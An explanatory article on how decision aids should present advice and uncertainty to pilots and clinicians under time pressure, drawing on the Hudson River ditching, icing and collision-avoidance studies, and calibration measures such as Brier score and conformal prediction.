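# How to display AI advice and its uncertainty to operators in time-critical tasks

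## Decision aids, operators and the shortage of time

A decision aid is a system that assesses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include the collision-avoidance unit in an airliner that calls out "climb, climb", the software that warns an air traffic controller about two aircraft on converging paths, and the monitor that alerts an anaesthetist to a patient's falling blood pressure. In *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Smith et al. (2025) list the main jobs of such tools in air traffic work: generating alerts, supporting fault diagnosis and recommending plans to resolve a conflict. The operator is the person who must act, such as the pilot, controller or anaesthetist.

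Many decision aids leave their users time to think, but in a time-critical task the operator has only seconds to minutes, and delay worsens the outcome. How a display presents advice matters a great deal in such tasks, because the operator has to notice the advice, read it and decide whether to believe it while still flying the aircraft or treating the patient.

### One emergency, from first sign to action

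On 15 January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed what followed almost second by second in its 2010 report. At 15:27:10 the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, said "birds". A second later geese struck the aircraft about 2,800 feet above the ground, and both engines began to slow. Within 13 seconds of saying "birds", the captain had switched on the engine ignition, started the auxiliary power unit (a small engine that supplies electricity) and taken the controls from the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles. Five seconds later he called for the checklist for a double engine failure.

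The checklist was itself a decision aid, on paper, and it suited the situation badly. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, since airliners spend most of their time high up. One of its first steps was to fly at 300 knots, the best speed for restarting the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The crew never got past the first of the checklist's three parts, and the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight engines that had not gone out. The birds had wrecked the engine cores, so the pilots could not restore thrust, and they had no instrument that showed this.

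Meanwhile the controller offered places to land. The captain turned down LaGuardia's runway 13 at 15:28:10, one minute after the bird strike, and then runway 31. He briefly considered Teterboro in New Jersey before telling the controller, at 15:29:28, that the aircraft would end up in the Hudson River. It touched the water at 15:30:42, three and a half minutes after the strike. Everyone survived, but five people were seriously injured.

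The investigators used simulator runs to test whether the aircraft could have got back to an airport. In 15 usable runs the pilots turned for an airport the moment thrust failed, and eight of those runs ended in a successful landing. In one further run the pilot first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the failure and choose a course, and did not reach the runway. A single run is weak evidence about the effect of a 35-second delay, but it suggests that the chance of reaching an airport was shrinking quickly. Sullenberger told the investigators that a turn towards LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". If he had been wrong about reaching the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land.

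### Four things a display can show

In *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, Atkins (2010) asked what a computer could have offered this crew. Atkins, an engineer at the University of Michigan, had helped build a landing planner for aircraft that have lost all thrust. The program first works out how far the aircraft can glide in each direction and lists the runways within range. It then ranks them by a weighted score that includes runway length and width, headwind, crosswind and distance from the edge of gliding range. It looks for the shortest flyable path to the top-ranked runway, and if it finds none, it tries the next runway. The process takes less than a second on an ordinary computer.

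Atkins ran the planner on recorded data from Flight 1549 at four-second intervals, measured from maximum altitude, which the aircraft reached seconds after the bird strike. At 4 seconds the planner found a path to runway 31, which had the best wind. At 8 seconds runway 31 was out of reach, and the planner found a path to runway 13 instead. At 12 seconds it could reach only runway 22, with little margin. At 16 seconds no runway was reachable, and the planner could not suggest another landing site because it had no information about terrain or rivers.

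A display built on such a planner could carry four kinds of content, and the operator would use each to settle a different question.

| Content | The operator's question | Example for a gliding airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | What should I do? | Glide to runway 13 along this path |
| Probability | How likely is this to be right? | 60% chance of reaching the runway (an invented figure) |
| Trend information | Where is this heading, and how long have I got? | Runway 13 goes out of reach within 4 seconds |
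| Contributing factors | What is this based on? | No thrust, 2,949 feet, 13-knot wind from the north-west |

Atkins proposed showing the crew the recommended path and the spare height the aircraft would have on reaching the runway. Spare height gives some indication of how likely the plan is to work, because a plan with plenty of it can absorb a gust or a late turn, but it isn't a probability. The planner only classed each runway as reachable or not, assuming a steady wind and a well-flown glide. The simulator pilots, who knew what was coming and turned at once, reached runway 13 in five of seven attempts and runway 22 in two of six. A display that showed the path to runway 22 without the odds would have hidden how poor they were.

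### Workload, awareness and trust

Whether any of this content helps depends on the state of the person reading it, and researchers have a small vocabulary for that.

Workload is the demand a task places on an operator's mental capacity. Experimenters often measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors including mental demand, time pressure and effort after a task. On Flight 1549, the aircraft had slowed to about 125 knots by touchdown, about 20 knots below the normal minimum for the flap setting. The NTSB attributed the captain's difficulty in maintaining airspeed to "task saturation".

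Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. The Flight 1549 crew had most of it. They knew that they had lost thrust and that the airports were too far away, but they did not know that the engines could not be restarted.

Trust calibration is the match between how much an operator trusts a decision aid and how reliable the aid is. If a landing planner is less accurate in gusts than in a steady wind, a pilot with well-calibrated trust would rely on it less in gusts.

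Operators can trust advice too much or too little. Overreliance means following wrong advice, as when a pilot turns toward a runway that the planner lists as reachable only because its wind data are wrong. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a pilot who has heard many false terrain warnings ignores a real one. The two errors need opposite remedies, so a designer who makes advice more persuasive to reduce underreliance may well increase overreliance.

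### How good advice can still do harm

Correct advice can still leave the operator worse off, because reading and judging it takes time. It helps only if the operator can notice it, read it, judge it and begin to act before it stops being true. The planner's first recommendation for Flight 1549, runway 31, was out of date within four seconds. A captain who spent five seconds checking it and then followed it would have turned towards a runway he could no longer reach.

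The investigators allowed 35 seconds for the crew to recognise the failure and decide, about twice as long as the period in which Atkins's planner could find any runway. To benefit from the aid, the crew would have had to recognise the failure, read the aid and decide in about half the time allowed. Atkins argued that a plan delivered in under a second leaves a pilot ample time to approve it, but the study included no pilots and left human factors to later work. Adding information to the display makes the shortage of time worse, and in some experiments operators took longer to decide when the display included a probability.

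Advice also takes attention away from the main task. In the last 85 seconds before Flight 1549 reached the river, the ground-proximity system issued 15 alerts, including repeated commands to pull up. The aircraft was close to the surface, but the crew already knew this and intended to land on the river. Airbus had a separate ditching checklist with a step for switching these warnings off. When the company merged the ditching procedures into the double engine failure checklist in 2005, it left that step out.

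The same problem arose on a larger scale in a longer emergency, on Qantas Flight 32 in November 2010, which Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) describe in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a review for NASA. An engine of the Airbus A380 burst during the climb out of Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The monitoring display listed fault after fault, each with actions to carry out. Over more than 90 minutes, the crew spent much of their time working through them. The list often sent them back to actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak was putting the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually they set the list aside, identified what was still working, built a plan around it and landed safely. The software had handled the faults one by one and could not weigh them against the state of the whole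 aircraft. The crew had to do that themselves, but the messages had been taking up the attention they needed for it.

### More information on the flight deck

A new decision aid also has to fit among the existing displays. Sarter (2024), in *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft*, a study for the FAA, compared the Boeing 737-500 with the newer 787, and the Airbus A320 with the newer A350, panel by panel. On the 737-500, which entered service in 1990, pilots read altitude and vertical speed from two round dials beside an electronic attitude display. The 787, in service since 2011, shows both readings on a single screen. It adds a small map with the route, arrival times, wind, traffic advisories, weather and terrain, and a panel of flight data next to it. The 787 also has electronic checklists and diagrams of the aircraft's systems, which the 737-500 lacks.

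Sarter confirmed that the amount of information, most of it visual, has grown, and also found that its location is less fixed. A round dial stays in one place for the life of the aircraft, so pilots learn where to look. On newer aircraft, pilots can move whole displays from screen to screen, and when a screen fails the system rearranges the rest automatically. Pilots can fit the display to the phase of flight, but they sometimes have to search for a reading they would once have found by habit. More of the data also arrives by upload, so the crew's job has shifted from typing information in to finding and verifying it.

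The growth is well documented, but how much it hurts performance is much less certain. Sarter notes that little experimental data exists, and the discussion of consequences rests on four interviews with aviation stakeholders, anecdotal evidence and general principles of display design. The overload that people infer from the growth is plausible and consistent with the two emergencies above, but nobody has measured it across these aircraft.

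### From expert systems to language models

Engineers have been trying to build better advisers for pilots since the 1980s. The best-known early attempt was the Pilot's Associate, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded and the Air Force helped to manage. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes it as a network of cooperating expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules drawn from human specialists. Banks and Lizza's *Pilot's Associate* (1991) describes five parts: one assessed the situation, one assessed the aircraft's own systems, two made plans, and one handled the exchange with the pilot. Schudy and Corker's *A Situation-Response Model for Intelligent Pilot Aiding* describes work on a similar aid for airline crews, which started from a model of how pilots process information. People in the field spoke of an "electronic crewmember" that would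 share the work as a human colleague does.

The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopters, a five-year, $80 million programme. According to *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, the associate's software rearranged the cockpit displays to suit the crew's current task. In 2017, Mosier and colleagues judged that such attempts had not produced robust and fully functional systems. They also noted that automation that reduced workload had sometimes left pilots with a poorer understanding of what the aircraft was doing.

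Expert systems needed someone to write their rules, but machine learning has since allowed aids to work from camera images, speech and ordinary text. FOR-DEC AI, from the company Kairós Aeroespacial, is one of the modern systems most similar to the Pilot's Associate. It shares its name with a decision routine that airlines teach their crews: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says that the system's reasoning is traceable and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. In September 2026 it was one of ten finalists in a competition held by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is drafting rules for such systems. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025)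 expects the same division of roles for some years, because today's AI can produce confident falsehoods and a person will have to check its output. In an emergency, that person must fit the check into the same few seconds as their other tasks.

Other products do something narrower. Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes the cockpit app ForeFlight Mobile, is working with the aircraft maker Archer Aviation to show controllers' spoken instructions as text in real time (Daleo, 2026, *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile*). AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026) adds that the model runs on the device and needs no connection in flight. A transcript gives no advice, but uncertainty still matters, because a misheard altitude looks the same on the screen as a correct one unless the display marks the doubtful words. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to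 the Cockpit*, describes systems for private and light aircraft, including Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses computer vision to detect hazards and help pilots avoid collisions. MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond* describes Air-Guardian, a system developed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tracks the pilot's eyes and assists when attention wavers.

Language-model assistants for airliners are at an earlier stage. Airbus signed an agreement in May 2026 with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* lists documentation and pilot assistance as the first targets. SyberJet, a maker of light business jets, plans an AI assistant called SyberPilot for aircraft that one pilot can fly alone. Ryan (2026), in *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*, reports that the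 company plans to start flight-testing the new cockpit in 2027 and deliver the first jets in 2032.

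## The form of the advice: describing the situation, giving a command or showing the limits

Suppose a landing planner has worked out that a gliding airliner can reach runway 13. A designer can show the crew that result in at least four forms. A status display shows what is happening and leaves the crew to decide what to do. A command display shows what to do. A ranked list of options and a display of the safe limits fall between these two. The limits display marks everything the aircraft can still do and lets the crew choose from it.

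| Form | What the gliding crew would see | What the crew still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | No thrust, height, wind, distance to each runway | Which runways are in reach, which is best and how to get there |
| Display of the safe limits | The area within gliding range, with the runways inside it | Which runway is best and how to get there |
| Ranked options | Runway 13, then runway 22, with the spare height for each | Whether to accept the ranking |
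| Command display | Glide to runway 13 along this path | Whether to obey |

Advice further down the table saves time because it leaves the crew less to work out, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice a mistake. For example, a pilot who compares the runways may see that the planner is using the wrong wind data, but could miss this when only turning along a line.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual vocabulary for these differences. It splits an operator's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and the model has a ten-level scale for the decision stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 2 it offers all the alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and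 at level 4 it suggests one. From level 5 upwards it also carries out the action, at level 5 only with the person's approval and at level 10 without consulting anyone.

On this scale, a status display automates much of the first two stages and gives no help with the third. A display of limits or a ranked list sits at level 2 or 3, and a command display at level 4. The form of the advice is only one influence on how much people depend on an aid. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) uses a model with three others: the aid's reliability, its transparency and the difficulty of the problem. A comparison of forms therefore means little unless the reader knows how often the advice was wrong.

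### Ice on the wing or on the tail

The classic comparison of status and command displays concerns icing. Ice on the wing can make it stall, or lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, which makes the nose drop. The pilot then has to pull back and retract the flaps. Because the two recoveries are nearly opposite, a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make the stall worse. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on looking for ice. Pilots cannot see the tailplane from their seats.

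Bragg's team was developing a decision aid that would use the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. Instruments measure airspeed, angle of attack, engine power, the positions of the controls and the force of the air on the control surfaces. Software uses these measurements to estimate how the aircraft is responding, then compares that with how it would respond without ice. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, turns the differences into a single figure for how severe the icing is.

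In 230 simulated flights, the network's error exceeded 1% of the gap between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one in only 0.31% of the moments sampled. Bragg and colleagues warned that this accuracy depended on a model of the control-surface forces that might not hold in practice. Early flight tests in a NASA Twin Otter detected the loss of lift as ice built up, but turbulence seemed to exaggerate it.

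The planned interface gave each step of the pilot's decision its own display. A strip of light across the forward view would draw attention to the problem, a status display would show where the ice was, and a trend display would show how it was developing. A command display would help the pilot choose a response, and markings for the safe bank and pitch angles would help the pilot carry it out. The interface would also continuously show the system's reliability.

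Sarter and Schroeder compared status and command displays in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group saw the location of the ice, another saw the recommended response, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had none. The experimenters made the information correct only 70% of the time, a much lower accuracy than the neural network had achieved in simulation.

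Accurate information helped both aided groups, and inaccurate information left both worse off than the pilots with no aid. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates without separating the two displays: 30% with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Weighting the last two figures by 70% and 30% gives an overall stall rate of about 39%, so on this measure the pilots would have been better off without the aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate with no aid.

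Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. A likely reason is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can still compare that with the feel of the aircraft before choosing a recovery, a step that an instruction to pull back skips. Status displays, which leave the choice of recovery to the pilot, gave only partial protection, since a wrong diagnosis also leads to the wrong recovery. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

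### One recommended route or all the safe ones

A display of the safe limits is meant to save the operator work while leaving the choice to them. For example, the ICEPro system helps pilots flying in icing conditions by adding live cues about the aircraft's flight limits to their displays. *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection* reports an evaluation of the system with 29 pilots.

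*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared such a display with a recommendation. Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator at Delft University of Technology to a series of targets, avoiding round areas of bad weather and keeping within a fuel reserve. Each pilot used three displays. The baseline display was a map of the helicopter, the targets and the weather. The advisory display added one recommended route. The constraint display highlighted every point where the pilot could turn and still avoid the weather, and drew ellipses to show how many kilometres each turning point would add.

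Both aids used the same algorithm. It laid a grid of 201 by 101 points over the area ahead, checked whether a route turning at each point would clear the weather, and measured the added distance. It considered only routes with a single turn, and the experimenters set up two situations that it could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two weather areas and needed two turns. In the other, a new weather area appeared on the map but the algorithm ignored it. These are the numbers of pilots who chose the best route:

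| Situation | Baseline | Advisory | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two weather areas | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New weather area | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

In the gap situation, the recommended route was safe but longer than necessary, and most pilots never noticed the shortcut, although all of them found it on the plain map. In the new weather situation, the recommended line visibly ran through the weather area. The pilots saw that the advice was wrong and did not fly the line as drawn. Surprisingly, half of them still kept to the side it suggested and went the long way round. Three of the seven pilots whose fuel estimates counted predicted that they had enough fuel for that leg and then ran short, compared with one using the constraint display and none using the baseline. With so few pilots, only the difference in the gap situation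 was statistically significant.

Friesen and colleagues explain the result with a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it. On the plain map, a pilot sees the obstacle, thinks of possible routes, compares them and picks one. The constraint display supplies the possible routes, so the pilot can go straight to comparing them. With the advisory display, the pilot can go straight from seeing the obstacle to flying the suggested route, skipping the steps that would have revealed the gap. When the advice fails, the pilot has to go back and do those steps while the wrong advice is still on the screen.

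Pilots preferred the advisory display. On the course without surprise weather, no pilot using it overestimated how far the fuel would last over the whole course, while pilots made four such errors with the baseline and five with the constraint display. The constraint display avoided the harm of bad advice, but pilots using it chose no better routes overall than they did with the plain map, and some found it hard to learn and laborious to use. The experimenters did not measure decision time, so it is unknown how much the extra work would delay someone with only seconds to decide. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) makes a related comparison for airline pilots, between recommendations and continuous support during a diversion.

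A more recent medical experiment had results more favourable to recommendations. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no aid in some cases. In others, a display organised the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also gave recommendations, 75% of which were correct. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both information and recommendations as with no aid. Information alone did not significantly improve decisions, but the two kinds of display did not differ significantly from each other.

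The recommendations themselves probably did not produce the whole gain. They appeared only after the clinicians had heard all the findings, and most clinicians had settled on an answer by then. Those early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% on the display with information alone, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. Clinicians corrected only 16 wrong answers after seeing a recommendation, which is too few to explain the gain. Chance may account for some of it. Wrong recommendations also did little harm here, as clinicians changed only two correct answers to incorrect ones after seeing them. A clinician who has already decided uses the advice to check that decision, whereas the helicopter pilots could accept the route before doing any planning of their own.

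### Collision avoidance and the case for commands

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide, displays a command to the pilots when a collision threatens. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how it works. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate distance, direction and altitude. It then projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If the time to the closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough.

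The pilot normally gets status information first. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the display highlights the other aircraft, so the crew can look for it and prepare. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory follows, such as "Climb, climb". The vertical speed indicator then shows the speeds to avoid in red and those to fly in green, which puts a command and the safe limits on one dial.

TCAS gives commands because time is short and because the two aircraft must coordinate. Two pilots who saw only each other's positions might both decide to climb. When both aircraft have TCAS, each unit sends the other a message that rules out one direction. If both units choose the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse. A status display could not provide this coordination, because the right action for one pilot depends on what the other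 is about to do.

The scheme fails when a pilot follows instructions from another source. On 1 July 2002, as two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descent advisory to the other. But the air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they did. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended, and 71 people died in the collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS rules at the time did not allow this in that situation. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now requires pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' federation adds that a crew should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

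#### How ACAS X turns probabilities into an instruction

The design of TCAS assumes that pilots will respond in a standard way, and the Überlingen collision showed the weakness of that assumption. ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, uses a probabilistic model instead. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* lists pilots who do not respond among the uncertainties in that model, along with errors in tracking the other aircraft.

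Engineers do most of the computation before the aircraft ever flies. They divide the possible encounters into as many as 10 million states, each a combination of positions and speeds. They assign a large cost to a near-collision and small costs to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision and finds the expected cost of each action in each state:

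Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action available from s′. The results go into a table of about 300 megabytes. Once a second in flight, the unit estimates the probability of each state, weights the costs in the table by those probabilities, and selects the action with the lowest expected cost.

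Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that the other aircraft will pass above and a 30% chance that it will pass below. Descending carries a penalty of 2 if it passes above and 40 if it passes below. The penalties for climbing are the reverse, and waiting another second carries a penalty of 8 either way. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.4 for descending and 28.6 for climbing, so the unit waits. A few seconds later, the chance of passing above has risen to 95% and the penalty for waiting to 10. The expected penalty for descending is now 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9, so the pilot hears "Descend, descend". The display never shows the 95%, because the calculation already includes it and a pilot with seconds to act could do little with it.

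In simulations, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. It did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 38% more advisories, because the engineers had not included those approaches in the model. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists versions for airliners, helicopters and unmanned aircraft.

#### Whether pilots obey

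A command helps only if the pilot carries it out. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, examined 1,176 advisories using a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. According to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the controllers' and pilots' federations, the study found that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%.

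Some of that shortfall comes from a strict test. Under the international standard, a pilot in level flight has 5 seconds to react to an advisory to descend, and the aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who correctly follows the advisory but takes the full 5 seconds to react therefore narrowly fails a check made at 8 seconds. Compliance was markedly better at 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. The radar data were also coarse, updating only every four seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration, and IATA planned to build it into its data service for airlines in 2025. Aircraft whose pilots followed the advisory passed each other with more vertical distance.

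Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, reported that pilots complied fully with the advisories in 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Having the aircraft fly the advisory automatically raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance when the advisory was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

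### When a command is worth the risk

Bragg and colleagues concluded from the icing experiment that commands may suit problems that need an immediate response, while status displays may suit cases where the pilot has more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. This rule does not settle the hardest cases, such as a stall near the ground, which is urgent and can be fatal if the pilot responds wrongly. A calculation can still show what the choice depends on.

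Suppose that correct advice is worth 10 points as a command and 8 as status information, which takes longer to turn into action. Wrong advice costs 30 points as a command and 12 as status information, because an operator who has to choose the action will catch some of the errors. If the aid is right with probability p, the average values are:

Command: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

Status: 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12

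The command display is better than the status display when 40p − 30 > 20p − 12, or p > 0.9. At 95% reliability, the command display is worth 8 points and the status display 7. At 70%, the level in the icing experiment, the command display is worth −2 and the status display 2. If working without an aid counts as zero, operators would do better with no aid than with a command display that is 70% reliable.

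The threshold is high because the command gains only 2 points over the status display each time it is right and loses 18 each time it is wrong, so it has to be right more than 90% of the time to come out ahead. Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability is therefore stricter than these figures require, although 90% is a demanding standard for an aid that has to work in rare emergencies.

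The figures are invented, and changing them moves the threshold. With very little time left, an operator may be unable to turn status information into action. If correct status information is therefore worth only 4 points instead of 8, the command is better above 75% reliability. Disobedience favors the status display. If operators carry out only 70% of commands, right or wrong, and an ignored command is worth nothing, even a perfect aid averages only 7 points with commands, compared with 8 for status information, and the status display is better at every level of reliability. The threshold would come back down if operators ignored mainly the wrong commands.

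The model also leaves out the other aircraft in a TCAS encounter. It considers a single operator, but the value of one pilot's climb depends on whether the other pilot descends. The model doesn't account for habit either. Operators who have seen an aid be right for months may stop checking its status information, and the loss from an error would then rise from 12 towards 30.

Its most serious simplification is using a single figure for reliability. The helicopter algorithm gave good routes in ordinary weather and poor ones in the two situations it was not designed for. An aid that is right 92% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% in unfamiliar ones. A command scores better at the average reliability, but in unfamiliar conditions it would score −6 points and the status display would break even. If the aid can estimate its own reliability case by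 case, a designer could have the display give commands in familiar conditions and only status information in unfamiliar ones.

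## How sure the system is, and whether its confidence can be believed

A display that switches between commands and status information needs an estimate of how likely the aid is to be right in each case. Many aids can supply a percentage, but "80%" can mean at least four different things.

Suppose an icing aid shows "Ice on the tail: 80%". The figure could be the aid's average reliability, the share of all its past diagnoses that were right. It could be system confidence, the probability that this particular diagnosis is right. It could be the probability of an event, such as a stall within the next minute, and that probability depends heavily on how common such events are. If the aid recommends actions, the figure could also be the probability that one option is the best. A landing planner might calculate an 80% probability that runway 13 is the best choice for a gliding airliner but only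 a 30% probability that the aircraft will reach it, because the other runways are even worse.

The most common of these mistakes is probably confusing the system's average reliability with its confidence in a particular diagnosis. A pilot who knows only the average can't tell which diagnoses to doubt.

### Where the percentage comes from

A neural network that diagnoses icing produces a raw score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

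p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

Here z(i) is the raw score for answer i, and the sum runs over all the answers. If the scores are 2 for the tail, 1 for the wing and 0 for no ice, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The network therefore gives the tail 67%, the wing 24% and no ice 9%.

The formula makes these numbers add up to 100%, as probabilities do. But as Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, it does not make the 67% match how often the network is right. A network trained on too few examples can report confidence far higher than its accuracy.

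Engineers can correct some of this after training by running the network on new cases with known answers and adjusting its output to fit the results. One common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing by 2 would lower the 67% to 51%, but the tail would still come first.

### Checking confidence against outcomes

To test an aid's calibration, engineers group its outputs by confidence and count how many in each group were right. Here is an invented example with 100 diagnoses, 70 of them correct:

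| Displayed confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points |
| 95% | 40 | 33 | 82.5% | 12.5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of advice that is correct against the displayed confidence. If an aid is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. This aid's points lie below the diagonal, so the aid is overconfident.

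The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 12 percentage points. The result depends partly on how the analyst groups the outputs.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one:

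Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A wrong diagnosis at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while one at 60% adds only 0.36. The aid in the table scores 0.214, and lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to test language models because the expected score is lowest when the reported probability matches the actual chance of being correct.

A confidence display can be well calibrated and still not help operators tell correct advice from wrong advice. An aid that was right 70% of the time and showed 70% for every diagnosis would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.210, slightly better than the aid in the table, but its confidence would never help a pilot pick out the wrong diagnoses. Researchers measure how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output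 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant 70% scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the aid in the table scores 0.64.

Relabelling the three groups as 55%, 65% and 82.5% would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.198, but the AUROC would stay at 0.64. Engineers can relabel the groups using only a record of past outcomes, but they need better information about each case to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that language models mostly have AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of the correct ones.

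### Listing every answer that might be right

An aid can also express doubt by giving more than one answer. Conformal prediction is a way of building such lists so that they contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. For the icing aid, the common version that Hullman and colleagues describe would work like this:

1. Engineers set aside 99 approaches that they did not use for training and for which they know where the ice was.
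2. For each approach, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true answer. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate and n is the number of cases.
4. In flight, the aid lists every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

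If the threshold is 0.80, the list includes every answer with a softmax value of at least 20%. In the earlier example, it would include "tail" (67%) and "wing" (24%) but not "no ice" (9%).

The method works because a new approach of the same kind as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the network's own percentages are badly calibrated, but the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A kind of icing that never occurred in the 99 approaches would break that assumption.

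Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over many approaches. The lists might contain the right answer 95% of the time in common conditions and 60% of the time in rare ones. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as holding for each individual case. The list also doesn't show which of its answers is more likely.

Some lists of possible answers are much harder to use in a hurry than others. A crew can act on a list of two reachable runways, since either will do. A diagnosis of "wing stall or tail stall" accurately reflects the system's uncertainty, but it leaves the pilot to choose between two nearly opposite recoveries.

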